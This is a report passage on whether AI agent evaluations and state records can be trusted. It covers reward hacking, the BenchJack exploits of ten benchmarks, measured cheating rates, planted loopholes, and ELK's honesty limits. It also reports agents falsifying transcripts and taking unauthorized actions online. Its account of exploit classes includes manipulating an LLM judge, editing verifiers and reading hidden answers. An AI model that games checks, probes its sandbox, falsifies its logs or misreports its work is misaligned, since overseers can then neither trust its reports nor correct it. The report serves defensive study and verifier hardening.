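To see whether newer models would do the same, Anthropic built a simulated version of the PyPI scenario. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 in about 30%. The two newer models did so only after stating, correctly this time, that the environment was simulated. Anthropic is therefore cautious about what these rates imply for real systems. Even a perfect copy of the internet could give misleading rates if models behave differently when they believe it is simulated.

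Testing on the real internet avoids this problem but puts other people's systems at risk. In a separate test, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 live internet access, and the model took a series of unauthorized actions online, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

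## How an agent can satisfy the check without doing the task

The models in Anthropic's exercises did real damage while pursuing the task in their instructions. Contrary to Premise 6, an agent can also pass the check without doing its task, even in a copy that behaves exactly like the real system. For example, an agent that can write to the refunds table could add a "processed" entry without paying anyone.

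If *w* is the state of the world, ρ(*w*) the record of it and *V* the verifier's scoring function, the agent's score is *V*(ρ(*w*)). When two worlds leave the same record, so that ρ(*w*₁) = ρ(*w*₂), the agent gets the same score in both, however much they differ for the customer. An agent that falsely records the task as done can therefore score as well as one that does it. If the false entry takes fewer steps or succeeds more often, training will favor it, much as training with Gaia2's early verifier favored empty answers that the judge passed.

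A false entry is only one form of reward hacking. An agent can also reach the required state in a way that defeats the purpose of the test, or tamper with the scoring program. Recording more of the environment's state can expose a false entry, and a log of the agent's actions can show how it reached the required state, but neither helps once the agent has rewritten the scoring program.

### The vault and the camera

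Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center, describe the problem with an imaginary vault that holds a diamond. An AI system operates the vault's defenses, in combinations too complicated for people to follow:

1. A predictor takes the camera's images so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next.
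2. People judge the predicted images, and a model learns to imitate their judgments.
3. The system carries out a sequence whose predicted images look good.

The camera's images are the record here, and people judge each sequence of actions by them. A sequence that let a thief leave with the diamond while the hacked camera went on showing it would look as good to them as one that stopped the thief.

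Christiano and colleagues think independent sensors, such as extra cameras that watch one another, are worth having, but they give two reasons not to rely on them. A capable enough system might find a plan that fools them all, and it is dangerous to need more and more sensors to protect the diamond from the system that guards it. Similarly, if the shop added the payment company's records to its own and then the bank's, each addition would make hiding a false refund harder but not impossible.

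Christiano and colleagues would rather train the system to report the information it already contains. If a model correctly predicts that a hacked camera will show a diamond, its calculations must somehow represent the hacking. Developers could therefore train a second part of the model, the reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They can supply correct answers only for situations that people understand, so they have to hope that the reporter also conveys the model's information accurately in harder ones.

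Two different reporters would do equally well in this training. The direct translator puts the predictor's conclusions into human terms, while the human simulator gives the answers a person would reach from the images. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* page compares a world where the diamond is safe with one where a thief has taken it and hacked the camera. The images are identical, so the human simulator gives the same answers in both. If the training answers contain a mistake, the human simulator reproduces it and so fits the data better than the direct translator does.

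### A formal limit on training for honesty

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, formalize this argument as theorems. They describe the agent's situation with a causal influence diagram, a graph of the environment's facts, the agent's decision and its reward, with arrows showing what influences what. An answer *y* to a question about a variable *Y* is truthful if *Y* = *y*, and honest if *y* is the value the agent considers most probable given what it observes.

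An evaluator *E* rewards the agent's answer *D* according to its own best guess:

*U* = 1 if *D* = *y* and *y* is the most probable value of *Y* given what *E* observes, and 0 otherwise

An agent that always gives the answer *E* would consider most probable is an evaluation simulator. *E* can be a person or any other mechanism, so a verifier that reads only the refunds table would qualify. Friedl and colleagues prove two results about "robustly capable" agents, which make the best possible decision for their reward however circumstances change:

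- If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the agent can learn to predict, every robustly capable agent is an evaluation simulator.
- If the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some in other situations, training may produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent.

The second result applies to the shop if every "processed" entry during training corresponds to a real payment. An honest agent and an evaluation simulator would then get identical scores in training. Later, the payment company starts rejecting some refunds after the entry has appeared, and the rejection notices reach the agent but not the verifier. When a customer whose refund was rejected asks whether the money has gone out, the honest agent says no and the evaluation simulator says yes.

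The results depend on several assumptions:

- For the second result, the training method must be indifferent between agents that perform equally well in training.
- The evaluator has a correct model of the world and errs only because it cannot observe everything.
- The agent and the developers think in terms of the same variables, so a question means the same to both.
- The agent is not mistaken about what it directly observes.
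- For the first result, the agent makes one decision for one reward, the best decision depends on the circumstances, and the decision affects nothing that in turn affects the reward.

The last assumption rules out agents that earn their reward by changing a database, so the first result applies to how an agent answers questions about refunds, not to how it issues them. The second result shows that training can produce a dishonest agent, but not how likely that is. Its assumption of indifference is also questionable, because a real training method may favor some agents over others with the same score, and developers can examine a model's internal workings as well as its answers. Friedl and colleagues suggest using such examinations to provide feedback but do not offer a solution.

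### Exploitable flaws in ten benchmarks

The theorems concern what an evaluator cannot observe. Many actual benchmarks have simpler faults, which an agent could exploit without hidden knowledge. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, May 2026) presents BenchJack, a system that uses a coding agent to find such faults. The agent works out how a benchmark computes its score, searches the code for known types of flaw, and writes an exploit that scores as high as possible without solving any task. The exploit must go through the benchmark's official procedure and use only information and actions available to a model under test.

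BenchJack found 219 flaws in ten benchmarks, which Wang and colleagues sort into eight classes. The shop's test could have any of them:

| Class | Example in the shop | Part at fault |
|---|---|---|
| Poor isolation | The agent can edit the verifier | the test environment |
| Answers within reach | The agent can open the file with the goal state | the test environment |
| Agent's text run as code | The verifier executes what the agent wrote in a notes field | the program that reads the record |
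| Manipulation of an LLM judge | An email to the customer contains instructions to the judge | the judge |
| Weak text matching | A message with many amounts passes because one is right | the check of the answer |
| Gaps in the scoring logic | A refund the verifier cannot read counts as correct | the state check |
| Trust in output the agent controls | The verifier accepts a result that the agent could have written | the record or the test's output |
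| Excessive permissions | The agent has administrator rights but needs only a refund tool | the test environment |

On nine benchmarks, the exploits passed nearly every task without solving any. The exception was AgentBench, a mixed collection, where the exploit passed every task in one database section but fewer than 90% overall.

Most of these classes have little to do with whether the query is right. Five of the ten benchmarks run software tests, and in all five the main flaw let the agent interfere with the tests or their output. The two benchmarks closest to state records are OSWorld, whose scripts inspect the results of desktop work, and WebArena, which checks the content of websites. OSWorld's main flaw was that it relied on output the agent could influence. WebArena's were answers the agent could access and weak text matching, both of which an agent can exploit without a false entry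 in a site's database. So if the agent can access the program that reports the result, it can get full marks without doing the task, even when the query is correct and the table is accurate.

Wang and colleagues then had a second coding agent repair the benchmarks. After one round, almost all the original exploits failed, but BenchJack found new ones. The share of exploitable tasks fell by more than half on only four benchmarks. After up to three rounds on those four, the share was below 10% for AgentBench and SWE-bench Pro and zero for OSWorld and WebArena. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench remained exploitable after their repairs. Wang and colleagues attribute such failures to the agent and the evaluator sharing an environment, a design that a code patch cannot undo.

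A rate of zero means BenchJack found nothing more to exploit. A different attacker might still succeed, because BenchJack both guided the repairs and tested them.

### What agents do in practice

BenchJack measures what an attacker can do when given the benchmark's code and told to cheat. Ordinary runs show what agents do when nobody has asked them to cheat. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards institute NIST, reviewed logs of such runs from its own evaluations and published the results in late 2025. According to its *Background* to the review, CAISI counts a solution as cheating if it violates the evaluator's intent, whether or not the model broke a stated rule or understood that it was doing anything wrong.

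An LLM-based tool searched the logs, and people checked each successful case it found:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Successful cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking puzzles) | 40 | GPT-5 used an online solution in three runs and o3 in one |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 498 | o3 read a later version of the code in two tasks; o4-mini fitted its code to the tests in five |
| CVE-Bench (known software vulnerabilities) | 15 | several models caused the required effect without using the vulnerability |

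CVE-Bench is the closest of these to a state record. Its scoring system monitors a target server for a specific effect, such as the server no longer responding. In one task, GPT-4o was supposed to exploit a known vulnerability by sending a carefully constructed request. It overwhelmed the server with data instead, and the server stopped responding, so the run passed. The record was accurate and the agent had falsified nothing, but the result gave no evidence that the agent could exploit the vulnerability.

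CAISI reports that failed attempts were much more common than successful ones. Every model tried at least once to guess the secret string that solves a Cybench puzzle, and none guessed right. On SWE-bench Verified, some models edited the tests, but the scoring system restores the original tests before grading.

In a later study, *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (July 2026) found far more cheating on Cybench. They ran 22 models on 23 of the benchmark's tasks and repeated the tasks with each of two prohibitions added to the instructions. One told the agent not to look for the solution, and the other listed prohibited actions and threatened automatic failure. An LLM judge, a program and human reviewers then checked the transcripts for signs of cheating.

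| Instruction about cheating | Tasks passed | Solved without cheating | Tasks with any cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.5% | 26.1% | 33.0% |
| Simple prohibition | 42.2% | 36.0% | 18.6% |
| List of prohibited actions and a threat of failure | 36.6% | 34.4% | 8.5% |

With no instruction, 21 of the 22 models cheated, and 78 of the 210 passes (37.1%) involved cheating. Kouremetis and colleagues put CAISI's rate on the same benchmark at about 0.3% of logs. These two percentages have different denominators. As a share of all 506 runs, the 78 passes come to 15.4%, which is still about 50 times CAISI's rate. Several other differences probably contribute:

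- CAISI counted runs that succeeded by using an online solution. Kouremetis and colleagues counted any pass in which the agent had searched for the puzzle or its competition by name, even if it found nothing useful, and also looked for agents that probed their own sandbox for the answer.
- Their agents had dedicated tools for searching and reading the web, while CAISI's had to do this through the command line or their own code.
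- Most of the 22 models are newer than those in CAISI's logs, where only o3 and GPT-5 succeeded in this way.
- CAISI's tool may have missed cases.

Kouremetis and colleagues also suggest that other evaluators' standard instructions may already have suppressed cheating. That doesn't fit CAISI's Cybench runs, where the instructions had not told models to avoid looking up solutions, according to CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*.

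The 26.1% figure probably understates what the agents could do, because they solved 36.0% of the tasks cleanly when told not to cheat. The 15-point gap between passes and clean solutions is better evidence of how often agents took a shortcut than of how many tasks they couldn't solve. Each model attempted each task only once per instruction, and one model's results are missing from the middle row.

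The 37.1% figure is also weak evidence about benchmarks that check a database, because Cybench checks for a secret string, which an agent can find on a web page. In the shop, an agent might learn from a published solution which refund to make, but it would still have to make the refund. Of the 167 runs in which agents cheated without being told not to, 161 involved web searches and only 15 involved probing the sandbox, which is the greater danger to a state record. The sternest instruction against cheating reduced the runs with web searches to 25, but runs with probing rose to 20.

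The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had similar results on its own hacking tasks, which come with explicit rules. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (2026) reports that every model tested attempted to cheat at least some of the time. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives a rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4. In the study by Kouremetis and colleagues, the same model cheated in 56.5% of tasks without any instruction and in 8.7% with the sternest instruction. The tasks and tools differ, but the spread suggests that no single rate describes how often a model cheats.

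Neither study found a clear relationship between a model's ability and how often it cheats. When AISI asked models about their attempts, the models described them as wrong less than half the time, so asking the agent can't replace checking.

How an evaluator scores cheating can determine the main result. The evaluation group METR (2026) estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at about 11.3 hours when it counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success.

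### Planted loopholes that keep a log

Transcript reviews depend on a judge's opinion of what counts as cheating. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) avoid this by planting loopholes and logging their use. For each loophole, the designer writes a function *h*(*o*, *a*) that returns 1 if action *a*, taken after observation *o*, exploits the loophole and 0 if it doesn't. A program can then count the exploits without interpreting anything the agent wrote.

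The first version uses text games such as Wordle, with a small simulated file system alongside the game. Depending on the game, the files contain the solution, a bug in the game's code, or a way to read or edit an opponent's instructions. Twelve models each played series of three games. Averaged over the four loopholes, the share of series with at least one exploit ranged from 8.5% for GPT-5.4 to 28.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast. The models exploited the bug most often (34.8%) and edited the opponent's instructions least often (3.8%).

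In separate experiments, most of the five models tested exploited the loopholes more often as the games became harder. Evaluators rely on difficult tasks to tell strong agents apart, but a pass in the state record is most likely to be false on those tasks. Models that had used a hidden Wordle solution once almost always did so again in later games.

Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, applied the method to the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench. They added a folder named "admin" with each task's solution and tests, and software that logs every access to those files. These are the shares of runs in which two of the five models opened the files:

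| Instruction | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.5% | 47.7% |
| Avoid any vulnerability that allows an unintended solution | 15.9% | 59.8% |
| Do not read the content of the folder | 0% | 16.3% |

The middle row is the most realistic case, since an evaluator who knew about a specific loophole would normally close it. Specific prohibitions can also leave it unclear whether related actions are allowed. When GLM-5.2 was told not to read the folder's content, it reasoned that it might still be allowed to run the files.

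Roth and colleagues describe their rates as a lower bound on reward hacking, because the log covers only the planted files. Accessing these files isn't always an attempt to deceive. In one run without any warning, Claude Opus 5 read the tests, said so in its final report and offered to redo the task without them. The notice in the folder explains what the files are for but doesn't forbid reading them, so an agent in the first row broke no explicit rule. The rates also don't carry over to other loopholes. Four of the five models exploited 78% to 100% of the tasks in a benchmark where passing requires violating the specification, but at most 2% in another test of reward hacking.

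### Separation and repeated repair

Planting loopholes in benchmarks measures the problem but doesn't close the loopholes that already exist. In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (October 2026), Zeng, Zhong and colleagues first looked for existing loopholes in five benchmarks of command-line work. They told three leading models to cheat but didn't give them the verifiers' code. The models found exploits in 409 of 1,860 tasks (22%), including 47 of the 89 in Terminal-Bench 2.0. BenchJack, which could read the code, had passed nearly all the tasks in Terminal-Bench.

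Their defense starts by moving the verifier out of the agent's reach and then repairs what remains:

1. A program runs a reference solution and notes which files it changes. These determine the first list of outputs that the verifier will receive.
2. The verifier runs in its own sandbox and receives copies of only the listed outputs.
3. A model in the role of hacker reads the verifier's code and tries to earn full marks without doing the task.
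4. If it succeeds, a model in the role of fixer changes the verifier, the agent's environment or the list of outputs.
5. The repair takes effect only if a reviewer finds that it keeps the task's requirements, known legitimate solutions still pass, and another model can still solve the task from the original instructions.
6. The hacker attacks the repaired version, and the process repeats until it fails or the budget runs out.

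In one software task, the verifier ran separately from the agent but still received the agent's entire working folder, so the agent could replace the real tests with its own. The first repair transferred only the file that the task required the agent to change.

GPT-5.6 Luna, a weaker model, carried out the repairs on 102 Terminal-Bench tasks, and stronger models then attacked the results. The rates for Claude Opus 5 were:

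| State of the tasks | Ordinary runs that pass | Attacks without help | Attacks with published exploits as a guide | Attacks with the verifier's code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.1% | 69.9% | 95.4% | 99.3% |
| After separation | 94.4% | 30.1% | 18.3% | 96.1% |
| After repeated repair | 91.2% | 12.1% | 5.2% | 63.1% |

Separation stopped most attacks based on published exploits, but hardly any by an agent that could read the verifier. Repeated repairs stopped more of that agent's attacks, but nearly two thirds still succeeded. An evaluator should therefore keep the verifier's code secret even after repairs, and should not assume that it will stay secret.

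Separation did little harm to legitimate solutions in this test. The pass rate in ordinary runs fell by about two percentage points for Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro and rose by two for GPT-5.6 Sol. The test may understate the harm, because Zeng and colleagues chose tasks that Luna could still solve after separation and for which they had legitimate solutions to test. Any task that separation had made unsolvable would have been excluded.

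Repairs made without these safeguards cause the check to reject more honest work. In a comparison with a single round of repair, Opus 5 passed 93.8% of ordinary runs when repairs had to meet the conditions in step 5 and 83.0% when they didn't. But the unchecked repairs blocked more attacks, with unaided attacks succeeding in 18.6% of attempts instead of 24.5%, so an evaluator who looked only at the attack rate would have preferred them.

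Other defenses involve the same trade-off. CAISI now runs coding evaluations offline. For hacking tasks, it still lets agents install software and visit selected websites, because agents had used the internet for legitimate purposes such as reading documentation. Its earlier rules for CVE-Bench forbade looking up any additional information about the vulnerability, which ruled out downloading the software's source code. CAISI now permits that download because a human researcher would often do the same.

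For the shop, separation means giving the agent a refund tool instead of write access to the refunds table, and running the verifier where the agent cannot change it. If the tool creates an entry only after the payment goes through, the agent cannot produce the entry without the payment, and premise 6 holds for that part of the task. Separation does not fix a query that ignores the amount, so the agent could still satisfy that query with a refund of 3 dollars. It also does not help if the software that writes the record alters or omits entries.

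## Who writes the record and who can change it

Even when the agent cannot fake a refund entry, somebody still has to write the refund tool, run the database and hand the tables to the evaluator, and premise 7 is that the evaluator can trust whoever does this. A trustworthy record needs three properties:

- occurrence: everything in the record really happened;
- completeness: every event of the relevant kind is in the record;
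- integrity: the entries are the same as when the software wrote them.

Cryptography can protect a record's integrity, but it does much less to ensure that the record is accurate or complete. Software can seal a false entry as easily as a true one, and it cannot seal an event that never reaches the log.

### Hash chains, signatures and checkpoints

In a hash chain, each log entry contains a hash of the entry before it. Suppose the shop's log lists a refund of 80 dollars, followed by later entries. If someone changes 80 to 800, the refund entry's hash no longer matches the one stored in the next entry. But anyone who controls the whole file can recompute all the later hashes so that the chain looks correct.

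Schneier and Kelsey (1999), in *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics*, address this problem for a machine that an attacker may eventually take over. Their earlier conference paper, *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, explains the method. The machine starts with a secret key *A*₀, which it shares with a trusted computer elsewhere. For each entry *j*, it then takes three steps:

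1. It encrypts the data and computes the next link in the chain, *Y*<sub>j</sub> = hash(*Y*<sub>j−1</sub>, encrypted data, entry type).
2. It computes *Z*<sub>j</sub> = MAC(*A*<sub>j</sub>, *Y*<sub>j</sub>), a check value that nobody can produce without the key *A*<sub>j</sub>.
3. It computes the next key, *A*<sub>j+1</sub> = hash(*A*<sub>j</sub>), and erases *A*<sub>j</sub>.

Nobody can feasibly run a hash backwards, so an attacker who takes over the machine after the refund entry gets the current key but not the key that sealed the refund. The attacker can delete the entry but cannot replace it, and the trusted computer, which can regenerate every key from *A*₀, will notice the gap when it next receives the log. But from the takeover onward, the machine writes whatever the attacker wants. The machine must therefore be "honest when the logs are written", as Kelsey put it in a 2006 message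 quoted in *Interesting bit of a quote* (Travis H., 2006).

*Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) describes a design in which the logging machine is never trusted. Each time the machine adds an event, it must sign and publish a commitment, a short summary that fixes the contents of the whole log so far. Outside auditors collect these commitments and can demand proof that a particular event is still in the log, or that the current log extends an earlier version without changing it. Storing the log as a tree of hashes keeps these proofs small. For a log of 80 million events, a proof that one event is present takes 3 kilobytes, while a simple hash chain might need 800 megabytes.

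This method depends on at least one honest auditor and on somebody checking every commitment. It also depends on the programs that submit events, which Crosby and Wallach assume can be trusted at the time they insert an event. For an agent, that program is usually the agent's own software. If the software never submits the cancellation of order 1043, the cancellation will be missing from the record even though the logging machine can prove that it kept every event it received.

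*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) applies these methods to AI agents and publishes a 32-byte summary of the log on a public blockchain at regular intervals. In tests, the system detected every edited, deleted or reordered entry, with no false alarms, and added about 48 microseconds per event. The paper lists completeness as "an explicit non-goal".

| Protection | What it can reveal | What it cannot reveal |
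|---|---|---|
| Hash chain | An edit by someone who did not recompute the later hashes | A rewrite of the whole chain |
| Signature | An entry that the key's holder did not sign | A false entry that the holder signed |
| Checkpoint held by an outsider | Any change to entries made before the checkpoint | An entry that was false or missing from the start |
| Independent record of the same events | A false or missing entry | An event that neither record covers |

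### What a claim has to name

Whether a record is good enough depends on what someone wants to establish with it. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, considers statements that companies make about their agents, such as "a person approves every external email". Zhao calls a claim auditable if it specifies four things before anyone looks at the evidence:

- the policy, including its version;
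- the actions and the period that the claim covers;
- the records needed to check it, which must be obtainable, and who writes each of them;
- the rule for reaching a verdict.

The claim "Our agent is safe" fails this test. An auditor can reach one of three verdicts on a claim that every action of some kind met a policy. The claim is contradicted if the records show that any action within its scope violated the policy. It is supported if the records show that they captured every such action and that each one complied. Otherwise it is undecidable, and the auditor names the missing record.

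A decision rule is sound if it returns "supported" only when the claim is true and "contradicted" only when it is false. Zhao proves that if two possible worlds leave identical records, and the claim is true in one and false in the other, a sound rule must return the third verdict, "undecidable", in both.

To see why, suppose that in World 1 the agent sent emails *a* and *b*, both with valid approval. In World 2 it also sent *c* without approval and left *c* out of its log. The log lists only *a* and *b* in both worlds, so a rule applied to the log alone must return the same verdict in both. That verdict has to be "undecidable", because "supported" would be wrong in World 2 and "contradicted" would be wrong in World 1.

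Signatures do not help the auditor tell the two worlds apart, because the agent's software validly signs the entries for *a* and *b* in both. An outside checkpoint of the log is also the same in both. The auditor needs a record that differs between the two worlds, such as a mail gateway's list of deliveries.

### Three emails in the log and four at the gateway

Zhao gives an invented example of a firm whose agent emails documents to people outside it. The firm's policy requires a person to approve each external email with an attachment before the agent sends it. The approval must be a grant, a permission issued by the firm's authorization server that names the recipient and the attachment's hash. The claim is that every such email in March complied with the policy. The agent's software, the authorization server and the mail gateway each keep records.

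The agent's log is signed and hash-chained, and it passes verification. It contains three emails, while the gateway delivered four from the agent's account:

| Email | Agent's log | Authorization server's log | Gateway's log | Verdict on the email |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tx-19 | sent under a named grant | matching grant, approved beforehand | delivered | complied |
| tx-23 | sent after someone clicked a confirmation in the chat window | complete, no matching grant | delivered | violated the policy |
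| tx-31 | sent, no grant named | lost for that hour | delivered | undecidable |
| fourth | no entry | no matching grant | delivered | undecidable |

Email tx-23 alone contradicts the claim about March. The confirmation doesn't change this, because the agent's own interface recorded the click and the policy requires a grant from the server. The lost log might have contained a valid grant for tx-31, so reporting a violation there would be wrong.

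The auditor could not have found the fourth email from the signed log. The agent may have sent it by a route that bypassed the log, the log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the same account. The gateway's log shows that an email left the firm, but not who sent it, so Zhao recommends that the gateway also record which program sent each message. Even without tx-23, the claim would have lacked support, because the auditor would have had to match every delivery to a grant.

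The proof and the example rest on a model with several assumptions, some of which are doubtful for real agents:

- Independent writers are accurate, and the audited party cannot alter their records. In the example, the firm's own identity and IT teams supply the server's and gateway's logs. That may satisfy the firm's management, but a customer suing the firm could regard all three writers as one party, and the lemma would then apply to their combined records.
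- An approval from a signed-in account comes from the account's owner. This is questionable when an agent operates its user's browser, since it might be able to click "approve" itself.
- The audited party may leave out actions but never invents them. An agent has little reason to invent a violation, but it could gain from inventing an identity check, so an auditor should not accept the agent's log as evidence of one.

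The gateway's coverage also matters, because if the agent can upload a document through a web form, it can send the document out of the firm without sending an email. Zhao accepts that the conditions are necessary but not sufficient, and that supporting a claim requires something like a gateway that no action can bypass.

### A hash chain over false entries

The program that runs an AI agent, called a harness, passes messages between the model and its tools and usually also writes the transcript. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of detecting false entries written by the harness: sealing its log with a hash chain and keeping a separate log outside the harness. Dai and colleagues made aider, a coding harness, omit one of the model's replies from its log in 14 runs and add a sentence the model had never produced in another 14. The hash chain verified in all 28 runs,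 so it flagged none of the errors. The log kept outside the harness flagged all 28.

The outside log has two parts. All traffic to the model has to pass through a proxy, which stores every request and reply. The sandbox separately logs every process that starts and every file that changes. A program compares this log with the harness's log. Anything that appears only in the outside log is an omission, and anything that appears only in the harness's log is an invented or altered entry.

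The result of none against 28 is a demonstration and not an estimate of how well the method works. Aider computed its chain over entries that were already false, so the chain had no way to fail, and the researchers knew which errors to expect. In harder tests, they changed one item in copies of ordinary records and ran the comparison on one record at a time:

| Records | Altered copies detected | Unaltered records wrongly flagged |
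|---|---|---|
| Five harnesses running DeepSeek V4 | 109 of 115 | 1 of 115 |
| Three harnesses running GPT-5.5 | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
| Two more harnesses, tested later | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |

The first row makes the method look better than it is, because Dai and colleagues wrote some of the exemptions for harmless differences after reading the records. With only the exemptions they had named beforehand, the comparison flagged 37 of the 115 unaltered records. They fixed every rule in advance for the other two rows, so those figures are more reliable.

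People and models that read only the harness's log did much worse. On 115 altered records and their originals, Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the originals as altered. Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged 85% of the altered records but also 42% of the originals. Panels of three human readers, deciding by majority vote, flagged 37% and 10%. Sonnet and DeepSeek V4 also could not tell aider logs with a missing reply from complete ones. The same models were good at working out what had gone wrong in a run, so a convincing explanation of a failure is little evidence that the log is complete.

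The comparison also revealed a fault that nobody had planted. SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness, accepts one tool call per turn. When a model sends three, SWE-agent rejects the reply, prompts the model for a single call, and saves neither the rejected reply nor the rejection. For this or a similar reason, replies were missing from its records in 19 of 28 runs with GPT-5.5, though such gaps were uncommon elsewhere. Of 365 unaltered records, 33 would have misled a reader, and nearly all of those came from SWE-agent.

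A harness can also send the same false result to both the model and the log. Dai and colleagues tested this by changing the output of a failing software test to a pass before either received it. The proxy stored the false result because the harness had sent it to the model. The sandbox's log revealed the change in all 11 runs where a test had failed, because it held the exit code, a number that shows whether a program succeeded or failed. A second record is therefore most useful when it comes from the place where the action takes effect. In the shop, that would be the payment company's system, not a copy of the messages between the agent and the refund tool.

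To test whether someone could evade the comparison, the researchers gave a model the rules and the outside log and, in each of two rounds, asked it to insert a false entry into each of 50 records. The original comparison missed 35 of the 100 false entries, and each of those 35 repeated a genuine sentence from the same record. A stricter version, which lets each genuine sentence account for only one entry, caught all 50 false entries in the second round but wrongly flagged 2 of 21 unaltered records from one harness.

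Every task was a coding task of at most seven minutes, so it is unclear how well the method would work for an agent that handles bookings or email for days. The method also seems far from common practice. Dai and colleagues had a language model examine the source code of 16 agent frameworks, and it found none that keeps a record an outsider could check without trusting the framework. A model from another company also found none.

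### Who should hold an evaluation's records

Benchmarks that check a database already have some of this independence. In Agent-Diff, the evaluator runs the copied services and takes the snapshots, and the agent can change the tables only by sending requests. Premise 7 therefore holds for the evaluator with regard to the final state, apart from bugs in the services. But independence alone is not enough. In PayPal's method, the language model that tracks state is separate from the agent, but it sometimes records the wrong state.

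The transcript is less secure, because the harness writes it and the agent's developer often supplies the harness. Gaps in the transcript can also make an agent look worse than it is. OverclaimBench used the tool results to determine which files an agent had read, so if a harness failed to save some of those results, an agent that truthfully said it had read every file would appear to have lied.

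Agents may interfere with the transcript too. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), on the incident in which OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, found that agents had tried to falsify their own transcripts, and had succeeded in places on a small scale, in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. Such interference would be hard to prevent in some popular agent software. In the four systems that Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) examined in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, the part that controls access to files runs with the same privileges as the part that processes incoming messages. An attacker who took over such a system with a malicious message could presumably reach any log stored there.

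The right person to hold the record depends on who would benefit from a better result:

| Situation | Who would benefit | Where the second record could come from |
|---|---|---|
| An outside evaluator tests a company's agent | the company | the evaluator's own servers and proxy |
| A company publishes scores for its own agent | the company | an outside host for the test environment |
| The shop checks an agent it bought from a vendor | the vendor | the payment company and the mail gateway |

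The model provider's records can sometimes serve as a further check. Dai and colleagues retrieved the provider's copies of all 708 model calls in their runs with GPT-5.5, and every copy matched the outside log exactly. This comparison guards against an operator who rewrites the outside log. It does not work when a model developer tests its own model, because the operator and the provider are then the same company. An outside checkpoint would at least prevent that company from changing its records after seeing the scores, but it could not show that the records were complete.

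Suppose the shop compares its refunds table with the payment company's list at the end of the day:

| Order | Shop's refunds table | Payment company's list |
|---|---|---|
| 1042 | 80 dollars | 80 dollars |
| 1042 | no second entry | 80 dollars |
| 1051 | 25 dollars | no payment |

Both records contain two refunds, so comparing the number of entries would not reveal any errors. Matching the entries one by one shows that a customer received 80 dollars too much, perhaps after a timeout, and that the refund for order 1051 had not gone out. The shop still has to find out why. The refund may be missing because the entry was invented, the bank rejected the payment, or the payment was delayed until the next morning. The payment company also does not know whether the agent verified the customer's identity, so the shop needs another record to check that rule, such as the log of the system that sends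 the verification codes.

### Current rules and draft standards

Article 12 of the EU AI Act, the main legal requirement in Europe, requires high-risk AI systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime, according to the European Commission's *Article 12* page. The logs should help people identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the product once it is on the market, and monitor the system's operation, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*.

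These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July, and Cuatrecasas, another law firm, lists the new dates in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*:

- December 2, 2027, for stand-alone high-risk systems in fields such as employment, education, migration and access to essential services;
- August 2, 2028, for high-risk systems built into regulated products.

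The first date would probably apply to an agent that screens job applicants, but a shop's refund agent may not count as high-risk. The Act also exempts systems developed and used only for scientific research, according to Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), so it would not require logs from an agent built and used only for a research benchmark.

As Zhao points out, Article 12 requires logging but does not specify which records would settle a particular claim. A company could comply with its general wording and still have no record of its agent's actions except the one the agent's software wrote. More detailed standards are being developed. ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on AI system logging, reached the final-draft stage in August 2026, and a European logging standard, prEN 18229-1, was awaiting approval in late September. Zhao had not been able to read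 either, so it is still unclear whether they require an independent record.

AI Identity Management System (AIMS), a public draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, requires audit records to be tamper-evident and sets seven minimum fields. These include the action the agent requested but not details such as the recipient of an email, so a log that met the minimum could list a refund without the amount. The draft does address the problem in tx-23, because it does not treat a confirmation in the agent's own interface as authorization.

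Two drafts from the US standards institute NIST cover neighboring subjects. NIST AI 300-1 covers documentation of models and datasets, leaving whole systems to later work, and NIST AI 200-2 covers evaluation. Zhao proposes that standards require approvals to state the exact details they cover, and that each deployment name a second writer for every kind of consequential action and regularly compare the two records. The second proposal would support premise 7 more than a stricter rule on tamper-evidence would, because a tamper-evident log can still be missing the event that matters.

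### Privacy

An independent record gives another party personal data, which adds to the privacy risks of wider logging. The outside log in *Hearsay* contains everything that passed between the harness and the model. For the shop, that would include customers' names, addresses and complaints. The AI Act does not excuse this, because EU data-protection law still applies to personal data processed under the Act.

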